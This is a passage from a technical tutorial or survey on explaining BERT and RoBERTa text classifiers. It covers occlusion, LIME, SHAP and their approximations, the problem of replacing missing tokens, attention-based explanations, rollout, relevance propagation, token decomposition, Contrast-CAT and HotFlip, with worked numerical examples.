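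## Scoring tokens by removing them: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion removes or replaces one token at a time and needs no gradients. LIME and SHAP remove several tokens at once and calculate a score for each from the results. All three can explain a classifier whose weights are inaccessible, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) therefore classes SHAP as a black-box method. However, these methods usually need many more model runs than computing a single gradient, and the developer has to decide what to put in place of a removed token.

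### Occlusion and redundant words

For a text x and a chosen output F, occlusion works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and record F(x).
2. Delete token i or replace it with a filler such as [MASK], leaving the other tokens as they are.
3. Run the model again and compute s(i) = F(x) − F(x without i).
4. Restore the token and repeat with the next one.

A positive score means that removing the token lowered the output. A 20-token sentence takes 21 runs, one for the full sentence and one for each token removed. If the tokenizer has split a word, its pieces can be removed together so that their scores don't have to be combined. When the model is very confident, the difference between the two classes' logits is more informative than the probability. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.995, the score is only 0.004, but the logit difference falls by 1.6.

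Occlusion fails when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 (positive) if a review contains "brilliant" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. In "A brilliant and moving film", removing either word leaves the other, so the output stays at 1. Occlusion therefore gives every word a score of 0, including the two that determine the output.

Removing words in pairs would reveal the effect. A 20-token sentence has 190 pairs, for a total of 211 runs. But a third word of praise would hide the effect again, and testing every triple would take another 1,140 runs. This is a practical problem with film reviews, because reviewers often state their verdict several times.

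### LIME

LIME removes random groups of words and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text:

1. List the distinct words of the text. Each can be present (1) or absent (0).
2. Draw at random how many words to keep and which ones, then delete the rest. Repeat this N times.
3. Run the classifier on every shortened text.
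4. Give each shortened text the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its cosine distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
5. Select at most K words and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the classifier's output from their presence. Its coefficients are the scores.

Because the list contains distinct words, a word that occurs twice disappears from both places and gets one score.

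A smaller width σ makes the explanation more local. With σ = 0.75, a text that keeps 10 of 20 distinct words gets a weight of 0.86, and a text that keeps only one gets 0.34. With σ = 0.25, these weights fall to 0.25 and 0.00006.

The choice of weights changes the scores in the "brilliant" example. Suppose, for illustration, that the text with both words has weight 1, each text with one of them has weight 0.5, and the text with neither has weight 0.1. The best linear fit then gives each word a score of 0.2. If all four texts have equal weight, each word scores 0.5. As the weight of the text with neither word approaches zero, the scores approach zero, which is the score occlusion gives each word.

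No linear model fits this classifier exactly. With equal weights, the linear model predicts 1.25 for the full text, an impossible probability. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and showing it to the user. A poor fit is a reason to distrust the scores. Randomness is another problem. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists unstable results among LIME's main weaknesses, including differences between repeated runs on the same input.

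LIME's best-known success on text involved a much simpler model than BERT. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. Because the classifier used only individual words, it didn't matter if deleting some of them left the text ungrammatical. It can matter for BERT, which also uses word order and context.

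### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP replaces LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a group's earnings among its members. Here the tokens are the members and the model's output is the earnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the tokens in the set S are present. The Shapley value of token i among n tokens is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

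where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the change from adding token i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i when all n tokens arrive in random order. The score is therefore the token's average effect on arrival.

For "brilliant" in the two-word example, there are two sets to consider:

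- S is empty. The weight is 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, and adding "brilliant" raises the output from 0 to 1.
- S contains "moving". The weight is 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2, and adding "brilliant" leaves the output at 1.

The score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5. By symmetry, "moving" also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change from 0 to 1. With three interchangeable words of praise, each would score one third. A word can therefore have a low score even if it is enough to decide the prediction alone.

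*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and justified it with three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and a base value to add up to the model's output, much like the completeness of integrated gradients. Missingness gives a score of zero to features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination of features. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof takes the value function v as given, so it does not determine what "absent" should mean for a word.

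### From a million runs to a few hundred

Each token can be present or absent, so exact Shapley values for 20 tokens require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 model runs. Practical software approximates them.

One way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders in which tokens are added to the input. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) applies this method to BERT and RoBERTa with 1,000 samples. The algorithm runs the model twice per sample for each token, or 40,000 times for a 20-token sentence.

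KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each set of present tokens by

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all sets with these weights, without LIME's limit on the number of words, yields exact Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier at both ends. For 20 tokens, a set of 1 or 19 tokens weighs 0.05 and a set of 10 about one millionth. LIME favours texts close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives a text with one remaining token as much weight as a text with one missing token. The user sets the number of sampled sets, and fewer samples mean larger errors.

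Partition SHAP reduces the number of model runs by grouping tokens into a tree. It divides the credit between two parts of the sentence, then splits each part's share in the same way until it reaches single tokens. At each split it averages over whether the neighbouring groups are present. If the tree splits 20 tokens as evenly as possible, this takes 300 runs. Game theorists call the result the Owen value. *SCAR* (2025) uses Owen values from the SHAP package to divide credit among pieces of generated text, because exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute at normal text lengths.

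The grouping affects the scores. Suppose "brilliant" and "moving" are in one half of a sentence and "superb" is in the other, and any one of them is enough for a positive prediction. Shapley values give each word 1/3. Partition SHAP gives "superb" 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because it first divides the credit equally between the halves.

| Method | Model runs for 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, single tokens | 21 |
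| Occlusion, single tokens and pairs | 211 |
| Partition SHAP, balanced tree | 300 |
| LIME with N = 5,000, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP | set by the user |
| Shapley sampling with Lu's settings | 40,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

These counts assume one fixed replacement for missing tokens, except in Lu's sampling, which draws new replacements each time. The model can process several texts in one batch, so 300 runs may take less than 300 times as long as one.

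Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation these methods need. *ShapleyOG* (2026) proposes a faster estimator based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that interpolate between measured points. One of its test cases is a film-review task with 14 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values in 16,384 runs. A developer could also use short texts to measure any estimator's error before applying it to longer ones. *TT-XAI* (2025) reduces the number of features in clinical texts by letting LIME remove only keywords and medical terms. Removing the top-ranked features then lowered the model's confidence faster than with ordinary LIME, with an area under the confidence curve of 0.668 instead of 0.742. However, the comparison used only 20 examples, and the restricted method cannot reveal when the model relies on other words.

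### What to put in place of a missing token

BERT and RoBERTa have no input that means "no word here". Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define a model's output when features are missing: use one fixed reference, average over replacements drawn without regard to the remaining features, or average over replacements that fit the remaining features. For text, these correspond roughly to a filler token, random words from other texts, and words sampled from a language model. Deleting words is also possible because a text, unlike a table of data, can become shorter.

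Deleting a token moves every later token one place to the left, which changes their position embeddings. It can also break the sentence or reverse its meaning, for example by turning "not bad" into "bad". The measured change in the prediction then combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the new sentence.

Replacing tokens with [MASK] preserves the text's length and the positions of the other tokens, and [MASK] appeared often in both models' pretraining. But BERT's pretraining turned only about 12% of tokens into [MASK], whereas LIME removes about half the words on average and KernelSHAP gives substantial weight to texts with a single word left. Fine-tuning data normally contain no [MASK], so the classifier has not been trained to classify masked reviews. Pretraining also trained the model to infer hidden words from context. If the rest of a review makes it clear that the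 masked word was praise, BERT may partly reconstruct it, and the word's score will be too low.

A simple check is to mask words that should not matter, such as "the", and measure how much the output changes. Scores no larger than that change are hard to interpret. A developer could also mask random tokens during fine-tuning, but this produces a different classifier, so it does not help explain one already in use. Unfamiliar inputs also complicate tests that evaluate explanations by deleting words.

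The unknown token is less neutral than it looks. BERT's tokenizer uses it for strings it cannot represent, so the token is rare and the model may associate it with the unusual texts in which it appears. RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any string, so the model had almost no training examples from which to learn what the unknown token means.

Replacing removed words with samples from a language model keeps the text fluent but can give credit to words that the classifier ignores. Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "Oscar", and a classifier outputs 1 if "brilliant" is present and 0 otherwise. When both words are removed, the language model fills in "brilliant" 20% of the time. When only "brilliant" is removed, it does so 50% of the time. Adding "Oscar" first therefore raises the average output from 0.2 to 0.5, while adding it after "brilliant" changes nothing. The Shapley value of "Oscar"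 is the average of these two changes, 0.15, even though the classifier never uses the word.

Replacements can also distort the score of a word that does matter. Lu gives the example "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labelled negative. In the variant "plot is fun but brief", the probability of "negative" was 0.03, but replacing "plot" with "practice" raised it to 0.51. "Plot" therefore seemed to be strong evidence against a negative label, mainly because "practice" happened to make that label more likely.

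Lu's remedy gives a replacement less weight the more certain the classifier is about it. The weight is the entropy of the classifier's output for the replacement, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for complete uncertainty. In deletion tests with BERT on five datasets, this weighting improved the scores for both random and language-model replacements, and weighted random replacements did best overall. Without the weights, random words beat the more fluent language-model words on three of the five datasets. Lu did not compare either kind of replacement with [MASK] or the unknown token.

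The remedy creates two problems. Because the algorithm subtracts the weighted output rather than the output itself, a token can receive a score even when replacing it has no effect. For example, if the text scores 0.9 both with the token and with its replacement, and the weight is 0.5, the token receives 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 from that sample. The scores also no longer add up to the change in the output, which was the main attraction of Shapley values.

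*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps left when LIME masks words. For each of 20 random maskings, the model writes one new text that keeps the remaining words unchanged. Half of the new texts are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction, and half to reverse it. Mihaila and colleagues compared methods on BERT classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability, with 50 examples each. They measured how reliably each method ranked words that human annotators had marked as important above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on sentiment, against 0.665 for integrated gradients, and 0.598 against 0.540 on acceptability.

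These results measure plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as better fidelity. The comparison with ordinary LIME is also odd, because a reported gain of 135% on acceptability implies that LIME scored about 0.25, far worse than random ranking. This suggests a systematic mismatch and not just noise from broken sentences. Twenty samples also cannot determine separate coefficients for 20 words and an intercept without a penalty that favours some solutions over others. When the aim is to reverse the prediction, the method preferentially masks words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, which may bias the scores towards the expected answer.

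### What complete scores cannot reveal

Better replacements and more samples do not settle what a reader can infer from a Shapley value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies methods that are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the total change in the model's output, and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorems do not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or occlusion (occlusion scores need not add up to the total change), but this does not guarantee that those methods are reliable.

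The theorems apply when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks. They show that a user who sees only the scores can then do no better than random guessing when deciding whether the model behaves in a certain way near the input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output.

A positive score does not establish that increasing a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not establish that the model ignores the feature. For example, a model with one feature may output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. Completeness then forces the score to be 1, whether the output rises steadily or climbs to 2 at the halfway point and falls back to 1. A small further increase in the feature raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. If the output instead rises to 1 and returns to 0 by the time the feature reaches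 2, the score is 0 although the model responds to the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for continuous inputs. They say it extends to discrete inputs such as words but do not prove it, and their experiments used tabular and image models. They show that misleading cases exist within a rich class of models, but not that such cases are common among fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than the theorems support.

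A similar ambiguity is easy to find with words. In each row below, the output is 1 when both words of praise are present and 0 when both are absent.

| Invented rule | Output after removing one word | Occlusion score of each word | Shapley value of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

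The Shapley values are identical, so a reader cannot use them to work out what would happen if one word were missing, but can find out by running the model once more without that word. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query, in which the user defines the behaviour of interest and then runs the model repeatedly on inputs that exhibit or violate it. They prove a guarantee for this approach and find that it can outperform more complex attribution methods.

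For a review classifier, one could ask how often the predicted label changes when another adjective replaces "brilliant". About 385 randomly drawn replacements are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to the chosen source of adjectives, so the replacement problem remains, but the question now states that choice explicitly. Scores can still help to decide which words to query, because a 20-token sentence has about a million combinations of kept and removed tokens, too many to test them all.

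*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, and proposes averaging SHAP values over several trained models. With BERT, this would mean fine-tuning several copies, and the average would describe the group of copies instead of the one that made the prediction.

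## Tracing a prediction through attention and the layers

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP treat the classifier as a black box. Other methods use the numbers BERT computes inside its layers to try to follow a word's information up to the [CLS] position. The simplest displays the attention weights.

### What an attention weight measures

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

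α(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(l)/√d),

where the sum runs over all positions l and d is the length of a key vector. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum Σ α(i,j) × v(j). Displaying the weights needs no extra computation. If [CLS] gives "dreadful" a weight of 0.6, it is tempting to conclude that "dreadful" accounts for 60% of the prediction.

BERT-base's 144 heads produce about 2.4 million attention weights for a text of 128 tokens, which makes them hard to inspect individually. A common choice is to average the last layer's heads and display the weights from [CLS]. But by the last layer, the vector at the position of "dreadful" contains information from the whole text, so a high weight on that position is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

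Attention weights also favour tokens that carry little meaning. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. An even spread would have given each [SEP] token about 1/128. At the [SEP] positions themselves, over 90% of the attention went to [SEP] tokens, so they were not gathering much from the words. This counts against the explanation that other heads attend to [SEP] because it collects information about the whole segment.

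Clark and colleagues suggest instead that a head uses [SEP] as a "no-op" when its function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and in that head, words that are not nouns attend mostly to [SEP]. To check this explanation, they computed the gradient of the masked language modelling loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, the gradients for [SEP] were very small, so slight changes to the large weights on [SEP] would barely have affected the output.

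These results are for pretrained BERT. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), [SEP] and [CLS] also receive much attention after fine-tuning, though how much depends on the task.

### Weighting the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a large weight can have little effect. A head adds up vectors, and the weight is only one of the two factors that determine how long each vector is. They write the output at position i as

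Σ α(i,j) × f(x(j)),

where f applies the head's value and output transformations to the token's vector x(j). They then measure the length of α × f(x) instead of α alone. In an invented example, [SEP] has weight 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, while "brilliant" has weight 0.2 and a vector of length 5. [SEP] adds a vector of length 0.4 and "brilliant" one of length 1, although [SEP] has four times the weight.

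A similar pattern appears in pretrained BERT-base, where the attention weight and the length of f(x) tended to cancel out for [SEP] (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34), commas and full stops (−0.25), and other tokens (−0.06). Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but the attention weights showed no such relationship with frequency. The small contribution of [SEP] supports the "no-op" reading.

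Vector length is a better measure than attention weight of how much a token adds to a head's output, but it doesn't account for direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector may not affect the class being explained. Vector length also describes only one layer, so it doesn't account for how earlier layers have mixed information between tokens.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

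The best-known argument about attention maps comes from Jain and Wallace (2019), a different Wallace from the toolkit's. *Attention is not Explanation* mainly tested older models, BiLSTMs with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other importance measures, and substantially different weights should produce different predictions.

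Neither held consistently. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model without recurrent connections, which processed each word separately before averaging. Jain and Wallace suspected the BiLSTM was the cause, because it mixes information across words before the attention layer weights them.

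"Attention is not Explanation" searched for alternative attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was practically the same. The positive class in a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, because a few words were strong indicators and changing the weights did change the prediction.

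Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. They ran four tests on single-layer BiLSTMs:

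- **Uniform weights.** Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. A model that hardly needs attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the model with different seeds to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. The weights were fairly stable on the SST film reviews, but varied considerably for the negative class of the diabetes task.
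- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On IMDB, this model scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.863 with uniform ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different weights. It succeeded on all four datasets, though its weights differed less than those found by Jain and Wallace's search. On IMDB, weights from such an adversary gave the simpler model a score of only 0.700.

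The two teams therefore agree that models can make similar predictions with different attention weights, but they disagree about what this implies. The third test shows that the original weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but it doesn't show that they explain a particular prediction.

Two papers question the adversary test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the second model also has to copy the first one's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar patterns and weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the method to produce different weights for question answering and inference tasks, so the result may not extend far beyond classification.

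Applying these findings to BERT requires some inference. Mixing is a greater concern in BERT-base, because eleven layers have already mixed information between the words before the last layer computes its attention weights. The replacement experiment is harder to transfer, because changing the weights in one BERT layer also changes the vectors from which later layers compute theirs, whereas the BiLSTM has no later attention layers. The uniform-weights test would also mean something different, because attention is BERT's only way to pass information between positions, while a BiLSTM can do so without learned attention. BERT therefore needs attention, but this does not mean that the weights in any one layer reliably rank the words by importance.

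### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to solve the mixing problem by tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the fact that each layer adds its attention output to the vector already at that position, through a residual connection. They represent this by averaging the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which gives each position a weight of one on itself:

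A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights across heads in each layer, then multiply the matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to each position.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the attention rows are (0.8, 0.2) for the first position and (0.6, 0.4) for the second. Averaging with the identity gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). For two such layers, the first position's share from token 2 is

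0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16.

The first product follows information that passed from token 2 to position 1 in the lower layer and stayed there. The second follows information that stayed at position 2 and moved in the upper layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes rollout in the same way, as a sum over paths. The full result is

| | Share from token 1 | Share from token 2 |
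|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Position 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With twelve identical layers, both rows would be almost exactly (0.75, 0.25), so rollout would no longer distinguish between the positions. Real layers differ, but repeated averaging can still blur a map.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that could pass from a position to each input token. In the two-layer example, position 1 has a flow of 1.0 to token 1 and 0.2 to token 2. These values don't sum to one because the method calculates each maximum separately.

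Rollout ignores the length and direction of BERT's value vectors, assumes that the residual connection and attention always contribute equally, and skips layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing propagation through attention, not how the model's internal vectors change. Rollout scores are also unsigned and do not depend on the class, so the maps for "positive" and "negative" are identical.

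The experimental support is mixed. In a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, scores from replacing each word with an unknown token had a rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. But in a sample of 100 texts, for DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST2, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

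Later results for rollout on BERT and RoBERTa are no more encouraging. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports deletion tests on eight combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, removing the words that rollout ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less than removing those that last-layer attention ranked highest. The other two were nearly tied.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It assigns the output score to the last layer as "relevance", then divides each layer's relevance among that layer's inputs until it reaches the tokens. Ideally each step conserves the total, so the token scores add up to the output score.

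Gradient times input is one way of doing this, but Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that it fails to conserve relevance in two parts of a transformer. In an attention head, a token affects the output both through its value and through the weights, and the two effects can make the total too large or too small. In layer normalisation, nearly all the relevance disappears. The fraction that survives is

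ε / (ε + variance),

where ε is layer normalisation's stabilising constant. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 remains. This is the same cancellation that can make a zero baseline useless for integrated gradients in BERT.

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants when computing the explanation. In code, this means detaching them so that no gradient passes through them, then running ordinary gradient times input. The model's prediction does not change, and the computation takes no longer than before.

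For example, layer normalisation turns the two-entry vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), because the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the output is the first entry, small changes to either input have no effect, because the standard deviation changes in proportion to the difference between the inputs. Gradient times input is therefore (0, 0). With the standard deviation held at 1, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5) and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

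Ali and colleagues keep ordinary gradient times input for the feed-forward network, but BERT's activation function there, GELU, does not conserve relevance exactly under that rule. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, while its gradient times its input is 1.08. Bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its result, also contribute to the output without belonging to any token.

Holding the attention weights constant also ignores how a token affects those weights. Suppose a query token determines whether a head gives weights (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) to two tokens with values 1 and −1. The query token therefore determines whether the output is 0.8 or −0.8, but the method gives it no credit for directing the attention. It can still receive credit through its own value or the residual connection, but a token with a low score may still play an important role in selecting what the model uses.

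Ali and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on most of their tasks, which involved text, images and graphs. AttnLRP (2024) is a later set of propagation rules for attention layers.

### Token decomposition

Token decomposition works in the opposite direction. It splits each internal vector into one part per input token and carries the parts forward. Rollout can be seen as a crude version that follows a single number for each token, whereas decomposition follows a whole vector. The general procedure for one BERT layer is:

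1. Apply the value and output transformations to every part, and combine the parts using the model's actual attention weights.
2. Add the parts that arrive through the residual connection.
3. For layer normalisation, subtract each part's own mean and divide by the standard deviation of the complete vector.
4. Pass the parts through the feed-forward network, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

Once the attention weights and standard deviations are fixed, every step except the feed-forward network is linear, so the parts still add up to the original vector, apart from biases. They may no longer do so after the network's activation function is applied to each part separately. With the simpler function max(0, u), for example, parts of 2 and −1 add up to 1, which gives an output of 1, but applying the function to each part gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Multiplying every part by the ratio of the function's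 output to its input, which here is 1, restores the correct total.

This repair can hide an interaction between tokens. If two tokens contribute 2 and −3, their sum is −1, so the output and the ratio are both 0. Neither token then receives any attribution, even though removing the second would raise the output to 2. Leaving out the feed-forward network avoids this problem but ignores about two-thirds of the weights in each BERT-base layer.

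If relevance propagation and decomposition hold the same quantities constant, they give the same token scores. Holding these quantities constant makes the model linear in the token embeddings, apart from biases, so calculating each token's contribution forwards or backwards gives the same result. The methods therefore differ in which quantities they hold constant, how they treat the feed-forward network and biases, and whether they carry each token's contribution through to the class logit. GlobEnc (2022) and DecompX (2023) are decomposition methods for encoders such as BERT.

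### Scores from the hidden layers and Contrast-CAT

A third approach scores the vectors inside the layers. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) multiply a layer's vectors by their gradients, on the grounds that later layers contain more information about the task. To relate these scores to words, they estimate which token each vector represents, using the output layer that RoBERTa learned in masked language modelling. The method relies on their conjecture that an output layer trained on the last layer of the pretrained model also works for earlier layers and after fine-tuning. Even if the conjecture holds, identifying a vector's token as "good" does not show whether an earlier "not" changed the vector's meaning.

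Contrast-CAT, the method that Han and colleagues propose, compares the hidden vectors with those of other texts. To explain a negative prediction for "It is very slow", it uses references such as "Exhilarating, funny and fun", to which the classifier gives a probability of less than 0.001 for "negative". For each token, it then proceeds as follows:

1. In every layer, subtract the reference's vector from the token's vector.
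2. Take the dot product of this difference with the gradient of the class score, and multiply by the token's average attention weight.
3. Add up the results over all layers.
4. Repeat with 30 references to obtain 30 maps.
5. Test each map by removing its highest-scoring tokens one at a time. Keep the maps whose average fall in probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and average them.

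The subtraction resembles subtracting a baseline input in integrated gradients, but Contrast-CAT uses only the gradient at the real text instead of averaging gradients along a path from the baseline. Its scores therefore do not generally add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Han and colleagues compared it with eleven methods on BERT and five on RoBERTa, using 2,000 test texts per dataset, or the whole test set for SST2. The table shows how much the predicted class's probability falls on average as 10% to 90% of the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so a larger number is better. AttCAT combines hidden vectors, gradients and attention, and TIS masks groups of tokens chosen from patterns in the hidden vectors.

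| Model and dataset | Last-layer attention | Rollout | AttCAT | TIS | Contrast-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Amazon | 0.424 | 0.327 | 0.527 | 0.560 | 0.703 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.412 | 0.282 | 0.470 | 0.494 | 0.687 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.386 | 0.329 | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.654 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.644 | 0.618 | 0.738 |
| RoBERTa, Amazon | 0.245 | 0.188 | 0.274 | 0.354 | 0.688 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.347 | 0.394 | 0.684 |
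| RoBERTa, SST2 | 0.260 | 0.195 | 0.454 | 0.524 | 0.686 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT had the best result in every row, with especially large margins on RoBERTa. It was also faster than TIS, taking about 2 seconds per SST2 text instead of 23.

But step 5 selects maps with a deletion test, and the evaluation is also a deletion test. In Han and colleagues' results, averaged over the four BERT datasets, Contrast-CAT scored 0.696 with the selection step and 0.556 without it, while TIS scored 0.534. The selection step accounts for about 86% of Contrast-CAT's lead over TIS. Other methods could also produce many maps, for example by varying the baseline input or the random noise, and keep those that do best in a deletion test. Han and colleagues did not apply such a selection step to the competing methods.

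The selection is legitimate if the aim is to find words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. But it makes the results weak evidence that subtracting reference vectors isolates what the model used. Han and colleagues also ran all the comparisons themselves and did not include integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP or Ali and colleagues' version of relevance propagation. A more informative comparison would come from another team, give every method the same selection step, and score the maps with a test that was not used to choose them.

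## Explaining by changing the input: HotFlip, input reduction and contrastive edits

The methods described so far give every token a score. HotFlip, input reduction and contrastive editing instead produce an altered text, together with the model's prediction for it. Anyone with access to the model can check that prediction by running the model once more, but an attribution score can't be checked this way. It is still debatable how much the altered text reveals about the prediction for the original one.

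### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip searches for the token swap that raises the model's loss the most. Trying every swap is expensive. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about 600,000 possible single swaps, each of which would need its own model run. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated all the effects from one gradient instead. They worked mainly with single characters, but the calculation carries over to tokens. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate and g the gradient of the loss at the current token, then

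estimated rise in loss = (e′ − e) · g.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to obtain the gradient at every token.
2. Compute the estimate for every position and every candidate.
3. Make the swap with the highest estimate.
4. Run the model on the new text. If the prediction is still the same, repeat from there.

For an invented example in two dimensions, let the old embedding be (1, 0) and the gradient (−1, 2).

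| Candidate | e′ − e | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1)(−1) + (1)(2) = 3 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1)(−1) + (0)(2) = −1 |

HotFlip would choose (0, 1), while (2, 0) should make the model slightly more confident. Both figures assume that the slope stays constant all the way to the new embedding. If the slope changes, the true rise might be 0.5, or the loss might even fall, so step 4 is essential. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once in case the swap that looks best turns out not to help.

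The estimate splits into e′ · g − e · g. The second term, e · g, is gradient times input for the old token, computed on the loss. In the example, removing the old token contributes 1 to the estimate and adding the new one contributes 2. A flip can therefore succeed more because of the new word than the old one, so its success does not measure the old word's importance.

The search requires a fixed list of candidate embeddings, but contextual models such as BERT and the older ELMo give a word a different vector in every sentence. Wallace and colleagues therefore built the list for their toolkit from the last layer that does not yet use context. For ELMo, they passed every word in a task's training set through the character-based layer and stored the resulting vectors. The gradient still travels back through the contextual layers, so the estimate depends on the surrounding words. For BERT,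 the table of token vectors can serve as the list. BERT adds position and segment vectors to these, but they stay the same during a swap and cancel out in e′ − e. The table also contains word pieces, so a swap can produce a string that the tokenizer would split differently. The final check should therefore start from the written text.

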